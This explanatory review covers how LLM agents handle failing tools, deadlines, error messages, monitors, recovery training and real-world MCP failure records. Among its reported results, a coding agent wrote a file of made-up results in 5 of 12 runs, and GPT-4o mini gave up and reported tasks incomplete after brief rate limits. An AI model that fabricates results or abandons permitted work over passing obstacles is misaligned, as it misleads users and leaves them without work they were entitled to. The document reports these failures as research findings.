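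Thinking before answering helped much less under a tight deadline. With 60 seconds, it earned 0.123 more per decision than answering directly, but with 2.1 seconds it earned only 0.005 more. Only 54.5% of answers with thinking met the 2.1-second deadline, compared with 98.8% of direct answers.

The researchers then recorded one answer per mode for 1,200 new decisions and applied the 2.1-second deadline to the recorded arrival times. Thinking answers that arrived on time gained 0.051 on average, and late ones gained 0.251. Multiplying averages predicted a delivered gain of 0.073, but the actual gain was 0.023. Making the prediction separately for groups of similar decisions lowered it to 0.047, still twice the actual gain. Direct answers delivered a gain of about 0.048.

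In thinking mode, 96% of on-time answers involved no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. The thinking may not have caused the whole difference, since harder decisions may both take longer and have more to gain.

In a repeat with 300 new decisions, multiplying again overstated the advantage of thinking, but this time thinking delivered slightly more than direct answers, by a margin that could be due to chance. The 2.1-second deadline was also close to thinking's median response time, where the formula's error is nearly largest. The direction of the error depends on what happens when an answer is late. When the researchers rescored the same answers as if a late one led to accepting the sample, multiplying understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

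Barazandeh and colleagues detected neither effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its average loss was 0.062 without thinking and 0.047 with it, with a 97.5% interval for the change from −0.030 to +0.001. The advantage of thinking grew by 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines, with an interval from −0.013 to +0.045. Sonnet's direct answers were nearly as good as Haiku's answers with thinking, so thinking may have had little room to improve them. The intervals include effects of a few hundredths of a point, so Sonnet's two modes may still differ.

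In a smaller comparison of six model settings, with deliberately more hard decisions, the best model depended on the deadline. At 2.1 seconds, Sonnet without thinking delivered the most, 0.284 per decision. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered only 0.047 at that deadline, although its answers were worth 0.454 when late answers counted too. From 4 seconds on, a faster and more expensive version of Opus did best. Multiplying averages seldom led to a worse choice here, and its net value differed from that of the exact method in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value. An engineer who multiplies averages may therefore pick the right model but overestimate what it will deliver.

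### The effect of a busy server

Response times measured on a quiet server can be poor estimates of those on a busy one. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests, with a 45-second deadline.

| | 8 requests at once | 56 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of thinking answers | 39 seconds | 87 seconds |
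| Direct answers on time | 100% | 100% |
| Speed of each thinking answer | 36 tokens per second | 17 tokens per second |
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens per second | 438 tokens per second |

The server produced three times as much text, so an engineer who monitored only total output would have seen an improvement. If the first token appears after *t*₀ seconds and the rest follow at *r* tokens per second, an answer can meet a deadline *s* only if its length is at most about

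$$r(s-t_0).$$

That limit fell from roughly 1,500 tokens to 600, while the median thinking answer under heavy load used about 1,260.

The test used one small model, and real requests seldom all arrive at the same moment. They might after an outage, when many agents retry together. The models would then respond more slowly just when the agents had the least time left.

### When to stop thinking

Rational metareasoning, a theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991, treats thinking as an action with a cost. An agent should continue only while it expects the improvement in its decision to exceed the cost of the delay. If *b* is what the agent believes now and *b*′ what it will believe after a further computation *c*, the value of that computation is

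$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\!\left[\max_a U(a\mid b')\right]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\text{cost}(c),$$

where *U* is the expected value of an action *a*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the resulting rule: when no computation has positive value, stop and take the best action found so far. The idea is older than language models. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applied a version of it to medical decisions, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) brought it to language models.

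With a hard deadline, an answer keeps its full value until the deadline and loses all of it afterward. Suppose the booking agent has found a fare that is worth $100 more to the traveller than the fallback of alerting a clerk. Comparing more fares would raise that to $130 on average, but the agent has only a 70% chance of finishing in time. Continuing is then worth 0.7 × $130 = $91, so the agent should book now. It should continue only if the chance of finishing exceeds 100/130, or about 77%. The same comparison applies to waiting before a retry.

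The agent needs to know the time left, how long the next step will take and how much that step is likely to help. These are hard to estimate, and the agent's own forecasts of running time are typically wrong by a factor of about three. The surrounding software can supply recorded times instead. These should come from similar cases rather than an average over all cases, because the decisions with the most to gain may also take the longest.

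### Choosing a mode that fits the deadline

An agent can avoid much of the risk by having a usable answer ready before it thinks further. Barazandeh and colleagues simulated this by requesting a direct answer and a thinking answer at the same time, then using the thinking answer if it arrived in time and the direct one otherwise. On recorded answers, this earned 0.008 more per decision than the better single mode, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live test at short deadlines found a gain of 0.0125, but the interval around that gain included zero.

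Another approach is to predict how much work will fit in the time left. Barazandeh and colleagues describe a method called Firm-Deadline Tool Control, which chooses between a mode with many tools and one with few, based on whether it expects the work to meet the deadline. A booking agent could similarly search several suppliers with an hour left, but call only the payment tool with two minutes left.

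The best choice of model also depends on how slow the tools are. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models of several sizes the same amount of clock time to play four text adventures. When the games responded instantly, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion in one of the four, because it could take more turns. When every action took about 50 seconds, all the models had a similar number of turns, and the 32-billion model did best in all four games.

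Ma and colleagues also tried to train the 8-billion-parameter model to fit its reasoning to the time available. They first trained it on worked examples that met their time limits, then used reinforcement learning that gave no reward for late answers. They tested it on maths and science questions, limiting the time for each to three quarters of what the model being tested had originally taken.

| Model | Competition maths, on time | Graduate science, on time | General maths, on time |
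|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| With worked examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, untrained for this | 33% | 43% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The fully trained model also answered 7 to 16 percentage points more questions correctly within the limit. DeepSeek checked the elapsed time on every question but still finished only a third of the competition problems in time.

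The training has a drawback for agents whose tools may fail. The reward for a correct answer increases as the model uses more of the available time, which encourages it to finish close to the deadline. A booking agent trained this way could find a good fare but have no time left to retry a failed payment.

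## Experiments on error messages, advice and recovery software

Engineers who can't stop tools from failing can still present the error differently, add advice, use separate software to detect or repair the fault, or train the model to recover. Several experiments from 2026 test such remedies by injecting the same kinds of failure with and without the remedy.

### The same error in different places

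An error normally reaches the model only as the tool's reply, at the end of a history that may be long. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether agents respond better when the surrounding software presents the same error differently. They used 13 openly available models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In four of the five forms compared, the software adds a sentence of advice suited to the error. After a temporary failure, the advice is that repeating the call should work. If the error names a wrong value, the advice is to correct it, and if nothing can fix the call, the advice is to tell the user what happened. Three forms put this sentence in a note that also describes the failed call and its error.

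| Form | Failed call and its error | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Guidance in the reply | Kept | Guidance after the error |
| Deleted, earlier message | Deleted | Note at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Kept, new message | Kept | Note in a new user message |
| Deleted, new message | Deleted | Note in a new user message |

Because the guidance states the right action, the tests measure whether a model follows it, not whether the model can diagnose the fault.

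In a first study of six models, five retried the failed call after at most 37% of temporary errors when the software changed nothing. When the software deleted the failed call and described the error in the user's earlier message, the same five almost always responded correctly to errors they could recover from. Without guidance, this change also made two models worse at stopping when nothing could fix the call.

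Even with guidance, deleting the failed call made two Llama models keep calling tools after unfixable errors, when they should have stopped. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of these errors with the conversation unchanged, but after only 2% with the call deleted and the note in the earlier message. Llama 3.1 8B also kept calling tools, and stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again". The models may keep going because deleting the call leaves the user's original request at the end of the conversation, as if nobody had tried it yet. Keeping the failed call and putting the note in a new message raised the larger model's rate to 100%.

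It is less clear whether the new message alone would have been enough. When the note came in a new message, deleting the failed call lowered average scores by 3.8 points for the smaller models and 1.9 for the larger ones. Woo and colleagues count these results as equivalent because they fall within a preset margin of five points. But the test could miss the failure that matters, because the average would fall by only about 4.8 points if one of the seven smaller models never stopped. Keeping the failed call is safer. Yang's advice to clear a failed attempt before retrying can backfire when the agent should stop instead.

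The choice between these forms hardly mattered for most other models. Excluding the two Llama models, the average difference between keeping the call with a new message and deleting the call was at most 0.2 points.

### Results on ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet

Woo and colleagues then took the form that keeps the failed call and adds a new message, and built it into the software that runs the model. This software has to detect failures itself and infer their kind, mostly from the wording of the error. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient failures, where Qwen3-8B's success rose from 3% to 43%. For permanent failures, a pass means only that the model stopped.

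The software gave the right guidance for 30% of these errors, the wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest. A comparison version that knew the exact kind of every injected fault scored a further 16.8 and 18.5 points higher, even though it put its guidance in the tool's reply, which had worked less well for most models. An engineer may therefore gain more by making tools label their errors clearly than by changing where the guidance appears.

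The software had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, where scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Knowing the exact fault did not help there either, so poor detection cannot be the main explanation. Loud/Quiet has 24 tasks with several user requests each, and it scores only the final state. One better response to an error may not be enough to change that state.

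The software showed a clearer benefit in a small test with a coding agent. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the software on. With it off, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 5.

The software has no information about whether a call is safe to repeat, so Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only when the action just reads data, is idempotent or has protection against duplicates.

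### Advice and a neutral reminder in AgentFaultBench

Advice usually gives the agent an extra turn, which might help by itself. To separate the two effects, Gupta compared advice with a neutral reminder in AgentFaultBench. When an agent tried to finish with required steps missing, the software could give it one more turn. That turn came with either advice that listed the unfinished steps and what to do about them, or just a reminder that the agent could keep or revise its answer.

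Gupta planned 1,944 runs, a third of them with an older version of the advice. The rest formed 216 matched pairs per model for the main comparison. A successful run needed the correct files and issues, the required checks and a valid final message.

| Model | Only advice succeeded | Only the reminder succeeded | Change with advice (points) | Possible range given missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
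| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | −8.33 | none missing |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses followed rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. The agent still had its tools but called none of them, and reported the work as incomplete because of the rate limit. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." The model may have treated a pause of a few seconds as a permanent block.

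Gupta could not confirm this, because the advice also contained prohibitions and instructions about when to retry. The nine tasks came from only three families, and the harm is not statistically significant in a test that treats each family as one unit (*p* = 0.25). Still, the result is a reason for caution about copying stop instructions from one setting to another. ToolMaze's warning prompt contains a similar instruction, but that benchmark counts stopping as correct when no route remains.

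The model may not need advice for a rate limit. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 21 of 48 rate-limited runs when the software waited but did not retry. One automatic retry raised this to 46, the same number as with the neutral reminder.

Gupta later revised the policy so that the advice drew on the software's own records, such as whether a change had gone through. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs with the revised advice and in 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. Both groups also had automatic recovery. The experiment cannot separate the value of the advice from that of the records. Removing the issue numbers from the advice made little difference (47 successes out of 48, compared with 46), but other information from the records remained.

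The newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gained nothing, because they already completed every recoverable case Gupta observed. The earlier advice had made Sol worse during bursts of server errors. Advice that helps a weak model therefore needs retesting when an engineer switches to a stronger one.

### Monitors for silent failures

Advice attached to error messages cannot help when a tool returns wrong data without an error message. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that checks each result against rules learned from normal runs. For a booking agent, the rules might require a positive fare, a reply about the requested flight, or a departure date no later than the return date.

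If a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and attaches a notice. The notice names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could call next, including substitutes. The agent can ignore the notice. The monitor uses ordinary code and makes no extra model calls.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent failures. They learned the rules from other tasks. The monitor raised completion from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%), and every model improved. In a separate test, a fifth model, MiniMax M3, rose from 5 to 20 completions out of 80. All agents already had ToolMaze's warning prompt, so the monitor helped more than a general instruction to check results did alone.

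In further tests, agents given the notice without its list of tools did no better than agents given no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Naming the exact rule had no measurable advantage over a general warning, although the test could have missed an effect of less than about 18 points. Knowing that a result is suspect evidently helps an agent little unless it also knows where else to look. *Hell or High Water* supports this, since most of its failed agents never found the function they needed. ToolMaze supplies a list of substitutes for its tools, but an engineer would have to write one.

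The monitor's benefit also depends on whether the fault keeps the agent from completing the task. On τ-bench's shop tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave orders an impossible status. With the monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 50 tasks, up from 6 without it. When they made payment totals inconsistent instead, the model completed 35 of 50 with or without the monitor.

The monitor misses many faults that its rules don't cover. Someone who had not seen the rules wrote a set of faults based on published incidents, and the monitor detected about 46% of them. It caught 83% of those that broke a rule about structured values, but only 22% of those hidden in plausible text. The monitor did not raise the completion rate on these faults. On 114 pairs of runs without faults, false alarms turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures.

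A second language model that reviewed each tool call before it ran raised completion by 3.75 points, compared with 15 for the monitor on the same tasks. It increased the cost of a run by 498%, compared with 7% for the monitor. The reviewer was adapted from a published one and used a different model, so better tuning might improve its results.

### Self-healing orchestrators

An orchestrator is the software that coordinates an agent's steps. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, designed one that handles recovery itself instead of leaving it to the model. It watches for signs of failure, infers the cause, chooses a response and checks the result. After a timeout, it waits and retries or uses another tool. It repairs malformed requests and searches again if data are out of date. A budget limits attempts, time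 and cost.

On 100 tasks with simulated tools, this design succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for replanning from the start. The gap was wider when each method had only one recovery attempt:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Replanning from the start | 88.2% | 94.3% | 99.3% |
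| Simple retries | 85.3% | 93.8% | 99.2% |

Diagnosis accounted for much of the gain. In a separate test with faults, removing it lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

The experiment gives little evidence of how much the design would help a real agent. The main benchmark simulates the language model, and its faults have the causes that the recovery rules cover. In a smaller test with a live model, all three methods succeeded in every run. The orchestrator's final check caught every plausible but wrong result in the simulation, while Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor missed more than half of the faults written without knowledge of its rules.

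### Training models to recover

Developers can also train models to recover from failures. An early method, *PALADIN* (2025), used over 50,000 example runs in which GPT-5 had added recovery actions after injected failures. Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning with failing tools.

*Bench2Robust* has the best documented of these experiments, because it separates the effect of training from the effect of help at run time. It trained Qwen3-4B on 937 shop tasks in which the right response to a failure was to retry, switch tools or stop. During training, the model's prompt included recovery notes that listed how often runs had recovered from each error on each tool, which tools could replace one another, and when to retry or give up.

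The table gives success on 402 new tasks, first with working tools and then with the benchmark's random failures, which affect up to about 40% of calls.

| Model | Tools working | Tools failing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notes | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained, no notes | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training did, and neither noticeably affected success when tools worked. Notes raised success by 18 to 25 points on timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed replies, but lowered it by 5 points on factual errors in the data. Training, by contrast, raised success on those factual errors by about 10 points.

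After each task, the software updated the notes according to whether the benchmark had marked the run a success, information that deployed agents may lack. On a larger set of tasks that included the training tasks, the untrained model's success rate rose from 23.2% to 37.8% with fixed notes and to 41.6% with updated notes.

Without notes, the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate function-calling benchmark, so the skill transferred weakly. The results come from one training run per model, and training did not reward models for correctly stopping when a task was impossible.

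Other training results are harder to interpret because the models also improved at the tasks themselves. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-8B's success rate with failing tools from 14.1% to 38.4% on one set of tasks, but its success rate with working tools also rose, from 26.2% to 62.1%. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the first rate by the second, and this ratio rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. If the ratio had stayed at 0.54, the success rate with failing tools would still have reached about 33%.

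Training can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), training with varied disturbances reduced failures after temporary errors from 808 to 702. The model gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 34 more wrong calls.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that performance clearly fell when 10% of tool calls failed during training, because the model completed too few tasks to learn from. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), Chen, Cai and colleagues avoided this by starting with working tools and adding disturbances only as the model learned to cope. Their Qwen3-8B scored 36.4% on shop tasks with disturbances, compared with 31.8% when it was trained by the same method without disturbances.

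### Knowledge of the fault and added delay

These approaches differ in what they know about a fault and in how much work they add to a run.

| Approach | What it knows about the fault | What it adds to a run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten error message | The likely kind, inferred mostly from the error text | Typically 170 to 1,080 tokens to process after a failure |
| Revised advice in AgentFaultBench | Records of which actions took effect | Extra model turns in some runs |
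| Outcome monitor | Rules from normal results, and substitute tools | A short notice |
| Self-healing orchestrator | A cause inferred from errors and checks | About one check per run, plus recovery actions |
| Recovery notes | Past recovery rates, and substitute tools | A longer prompt |
| Training alone | Only what the agent sees | No separate helper |

Several of the largest gains came from giving the agent information it would otherwise lack or have to work out, such as the exact kind of fault or the name of a substitute tool. This information can go out of date, as the agents' written memory did in ScrambleToolBench when tools changed names.

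None of these experiments varied the deadline. Gupta capped each run at 180 seconds but did not compare different caps. Babu and Agrawal's design includes a time budget, but their experiments varied only the number of attempts. In the other experiments, a recovery counted the same however long it took.

A rewritten error message or a monitor's notice should add little delay, because neither needs another model call. Helpers that call a model could use up the time they are meant to save. At ten seconds per call, the 6.4 extra calls that RetryRealistic's checking agent averaged would take 64 seconds, too long for a booking agent whose hold expires in one minute.

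## Records of failures in deployed tools

Researchers chose the failures in the experiments so far, such as ScrambleToolBench's random timeouts and ToolMaze's silent failures. Only records from deployed tools can show whether agents encounter similar failures in real use.

Many of these records concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common interface between agents and tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Any agent that follows the protocol can call a tool through a program called a server. Developers of open-source servers discuss bugs in public, mostly on the code-hosting site GitHub, so researchers can read a large record of what goes wrong.

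### Failures in 57,240 issue threads

Iannillo and colleagues used this record to build MCP-Injector, software that sits between an agent and its tools and makes calls fail. In September 2025 they gathered 1,774 active public repositories from two lists of servers. They downloaded up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each, along with the comments. After removing duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, they had 57,240 threads left.

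GPT-4o then classified each thread by the kind of failure and by how long the failure lasted. About three quarters described no failure, and another 1,005 were too unclear to place. The other 13,824 divide as follows:

| Failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Wrong or malformed result | 2,421 | 217 | 2 | 19.1% |
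| Late or missing reply | 1,120 | 218 | 5 | 9.7% |
| Share of all | 91.3% | 8.0% | 0.75% | |

As a check, two researchers classified 117 of the threads by hand. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for its duration. These figures appear to measure agreement between the two researchers. If so, they show that the categories are clear, but not how often GPT-4o picked the right one.

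Only five of the 13,824 threads describe a late or missing reply that cleared up on its own, so the table, taken at face value, would make ScrambleToolBench look unrealistic.

### Why issue trackers favour lasting faults

The mix of faults in bug reports does not give failure rates, and it is not evidence that random timeouts are rare. A traveller whose payment times out once and then goes through has no reason to file a report. If the payment tool rejects every card, someone will report it soon, and the developer can reproduce the fault and discuss it at length. Each thread counts once whether the fault spoiled one call or a million, and nobody files a thread about a call that worked.

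Permanent failures outnumber transient ones in the threads by about 121 to 1. But if people were 1,000 times as likely to report a permanent failure as a transient one, transient failures would be about eight times as common as permanent ones. Nobody has measured this reporting bias for agent tools. In Hou and Shin's figures for computer hardware, which count errors instead of complaints, permanent faults were a small minority.

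Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) provide a partial check in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, because they assigned 419 labels to closed bug reports about MCP servers and then surveyed 41 developers who work with such servers.

| Fault | Labels (of 419) | Respondents who had met it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or slowdown of the underlying infrastructure | 1 | 29% |
| Mistimed connection between a tool and the service behind it | 1 | 39% |
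| Tool wrongly registered, or invisible to the agent | 19 | 27% |

The third fault, which usually lasts until someone fixes the code, produced 19 times as many labels as either of the others, although slightly fewer respondents had encountered it. This would make sense if people seldom report short-lived faults to the tracker. But the survey was small, and the two rankings broadly agreed across all fault types, with a correlation of 0.59.

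Researchers can add to the bias when they select reports. Before labelling, Taraghi and colleagues discarded 309 of 3,591 bug reports because developers had closed them as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. This filter is sensible for studying defects in code, but it may exclude random timeouts because they are hard to reproduce.

### Agents under the reported mix

Iannillo and colleagues then tested agents with failures drawn from their mix. They ran 25 tasks with two openly available models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They ran each combination of task, model and framework three times without the failure injector, three times with it idle and three times with it injecting failures, for 1,350 runs in all.

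GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and unfinished runs scored zero. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The share of finished runs fell only from 99% to 96% for the smaller model and from 97% to 91% for the larger one, so nearly all of the loss came from worse answers.

The size of that loss depends heavily on how the injector applies the mix. It draws a failure at the first tool call, and if the failure is permanent, every later call to every tool fails the same way. Of the 1,905 failures it injected, all but nine were permanent. Most of these agents had no working tool left, so neither retrying nor switching tools could help. A real permanent fault more often disables one tool or server.

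An agent in that position should report the problem, but the scoring, unlike ToolMaze's, gave no credit for doing so. In one run, an agent explained that it could not query the map search, offered to try another approach, and received zero on every measure. Scores fell least where the model could answer from memory. They fell 19% on the unit-conversion task and 97% on a task about current trends in games.

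In the most common kind of wrong result, the injector replaced about 35% of the words in a reply with random values, which a careful reader should notice more easily than yesterday's fare. The experiment shows that these agents cope badly when their tools are broken throughout a run. It provides almost no evidence about random failures, because the nine failures that were not permanent are too few to analyse.

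### Model size and agent framework

The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, where 1 is the whole normal score, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37. That interval includes substantial effects in either direction, so the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". Every tool was down, so a better model also had little chance to show that it could recover. The fitted trend in ToolMaze also showed only a small recovery advantage for larger models, but neither experiment settles whether scale helps.

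The agent framework made a visible difference to what happened straight after a failed call:

| Framework | Called another tool | Repeated the same tool | Stopped and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench's own loop | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |

The same two models ran in all three, so the software around them must account for much of this. MCP-Bench's loop prompts the model for a new list of tools in every round and has an explicit setting for whether to continue. In the other two, the run ends as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. If an agent gives up too early, an engineer may therefore be able to fix it without changing the model.

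The evidence that one framework copes better with failures is only suggestive. Under failures, LangChain's scores fell by 0.93 points less than those of MCP-Bench's loop (*p* = 0.048) and 0.84 points less than those of the OpenAI framework (*p* = 0.074), but these *p*-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Agents in MCP-Bench's loop also made far more calls, so they encountered an average of 8.6 failures per run, compared with about two in the other frameworks.

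Iannillo and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the larger model in MCP-Bench's loop. In the runs they examined, the model never worked out whether a failure was permanent. It usually guessed that it had used the wrong parameters and tried a small variation or a similar tool. In the longest case, it repeated a failing call 12 times in a row.

### Errors on live servers

Agents also meet unplanned errors. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real servers, whose tools returned rate limits, temporary errors and mismatched data formats. The results reflect the servers' behavior in May 2026.

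A language model classified about 6,900 failed runs by their main cause. It attributed 10.3% of them to a failure to recover from a tool error, which is about 700 runs, or 3.5% of all 20,000 runs. Stopping before the agent had all the evidence was more common, at 18.7% of failures. Failed recovery accounted for 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and about 2.5% of its runs, compared with 19% of GLM-4.7's failures and about 8% of its runs. Recovery rates can't be calculated from these percentages because the totals include runs without tool errors.

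Bandi and colleagues chose stable, well-documented servers and gave agents up to 100 calls per task. Publicly listed servers are often less reliable. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes an earlier project that collected 64,611 servers and, even after attempting repairs, got only 37,288 running well enough to test. *Exposed by Design*, a 2026 security scan, reports that 193 of 464 servers reachable over the internet (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later. Many were probably short-lived trials on shared hosting, so the figure doesn't apply to a tool that a company pays for and monitors, but an agent that picks tools from an open directory is likely to find some of them unavailable.

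Many tool errors also start with the agent's own request. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that, in one coding-agent benchmark, a file-editing tool failed on 95% of 2,757 calls from one configuration of the Gemma model and on 12% of 179 calls from another. The tool was the same, so the difference probably came from the model's requests. The errors that *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists from its logs include empty arguments and nonexistent files, as well as a browser that wasn't installed, none of which retrying would fix.

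*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of error in agents connected to supercomputers. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, moved files and ran analyses at two US computing centres. When one analysis failed, the agent read the error message and corrected the request it had written wrongly. Agents also sent file transfers to the wrong paths, found the error when they checked the status, and sent them again correctly. But they repeated mistakes within a session and didn't always finish their assigned steps. Both recoveries followed error messages that identified the problem. The paper gives no counts and no example of an agent dealing with a tool that failed at random.

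### Failed model calls

The best production data on failure rates covers calls to the language model rather than to tools. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses monitoring data from more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of their model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors were caused by rate limits. In March, 2% returned an error, and rate limits caused almost a third of those errors.

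Rate limits therefore stopped about 3% of calls in February and about 0.6% in March. They usually clear by themselves, so these are the short-lived failures that hardly appear in the issue threads. The fivefold drop within a month suggests that they cluster in time. If errors were independent, a run with ten model calls would meet at least one error 40% of the time at February's overall error rate and 18% of the time at March's. Clustering would lower both percentages.

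When a call to the model itself fails, the model can't handle the error as it could a failed tool call, because it never produced an answer. The surrounding software has to wait, retry or use another model, so the advice and training that help agents with tool errors don't help here.

Datadog also describes how retries can prolong a failure. Many agents often share one limit on calls. When a long-running agent hits that limit, its automatic retries add to the load, and a short burst can become a lasting failure for all of them. Datadog presents this as a pattern and gives no dated case or count.

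### Incident reports and surveys

Detailed public reports on single incidents with deployed agents appear to be rare, and most such systems are proprietary. Bug reports are the nearest substitute. Taraghi and colleagues assigned 419 labels to such reports, and 16 of them concern timing between a server and the application that runs the agent. In some cases the application sent requests before the server had finished starting, and in others one long task blocked everything after it until the calls timed out. Three more concern lost or mixed-up state. Two describe information leaking from one session into another, and the third describes a session that kept using old settings after they had changed. A booking agent with that last fault could keep charging the previous traveller's card without receiving an error.

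Surveys provide more information about the conditions in which agents encounter faults than about the faults themselves. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the 60 respondents to one question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Of the 53 respondents to another, 66% could accept a response time of minutes or longer.

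Both answers describe conditions that make failures easier to handle. Fewer failures occur in a short run, and a person is nearby when the agent stops. An agent with minutes to spare can also wait before it retries, which the experiments with the strictest time limits don't allow. Only five of the 20 teams needed responses in real time, including teams that build voice agents. The experiments with a running clock match their situation more closely.

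Respondents most often ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge. But the recurring problems in the interviews were missing test sets, wrong answers on complex tasks and old systems that are hard to connect to, not failing tools. Such failures may be rare in these systems, or the teams may have designed around them, since several teams let agents only read data or try changes in a sandbox first. The sample overrepresents the researchers' own contacts and successful projects, so it was unlikely to include an agent that kept failing.

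### What operational logs would add

A company that runs agents can record every tool call, including the successful ones. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes software that handles all of a company's tool calls. The software counts errors by tool and type, which helps distinguish brief network trouble from a defect in one tool. Dividing those counts by the number of calls would give the failure rate, which issue threads can't provide.

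If the log also records when each call happened and which run it belonged to, an engineer could estimate how often an immediate retry works, how much more often a retry works after a minute's wait, and how many outages last longer than a typical deadline. The formulas for retries and time limits require these estimates. The engineer could also use them to judge whether an injected failure rate of 15% is harsh or mild for a particular tool.

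Ordinary logs record silent failures as successes, so finding them takes extra work. For example, a command may change on its way to the program that runs it and still run without an error, so an error count would miss it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), researchers studied 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued at one company over 11 weeks. They picked out 11,982 whose wording put them at risk of such changes, then replayed the recorded commands to see which ones changed.

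Logs also depend on when the agent chooses to retry. If an agent retries only when the error message includes "try again later", its retries will succeed more often than retries after other errors would. To find out how well a different retry rule would work, an engineer would have to randomly vary the rule across real runs or inject the recorded failures in a test.

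## Stress tests as part of reliability engineering

Companies that run large online services had standard ways of handling failed calls long before language-model agents existed. They limit how long a call may take, space out and cap retries, and deliberately cause failures to check that these protections work. Agents need the same protections, but a language model can also rewrite a rejected request, which ordinary client software seldom can, and it may respond differently each time it gets the same error.

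### Timeouts and backoff

A timeout is the longest that a client waits for a reply. If it is too short, the client treats slow successes as failures and retries them needlessly. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends first deciding how often the client may give up on a call that would have worked. If the limit is one call in 1,000, the timeout should be the time within which 99.9% of calls finish.

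Very long timeouts are also harmful. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 per second, and each normally takes a tenth of a second. If 5% of requests begin to hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hanging requests alone need five times the service's capacity, and about 80% of all requests fail.

Backoff means waiting before each retry, usually twice as long each time. If the first wait is one second, five waits add up to 31 seconds and ten add up to 17 minutes, so software typically caps both the wait and the number of retries. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that clients that failed at the same time don't all retry at once and overload the server again.

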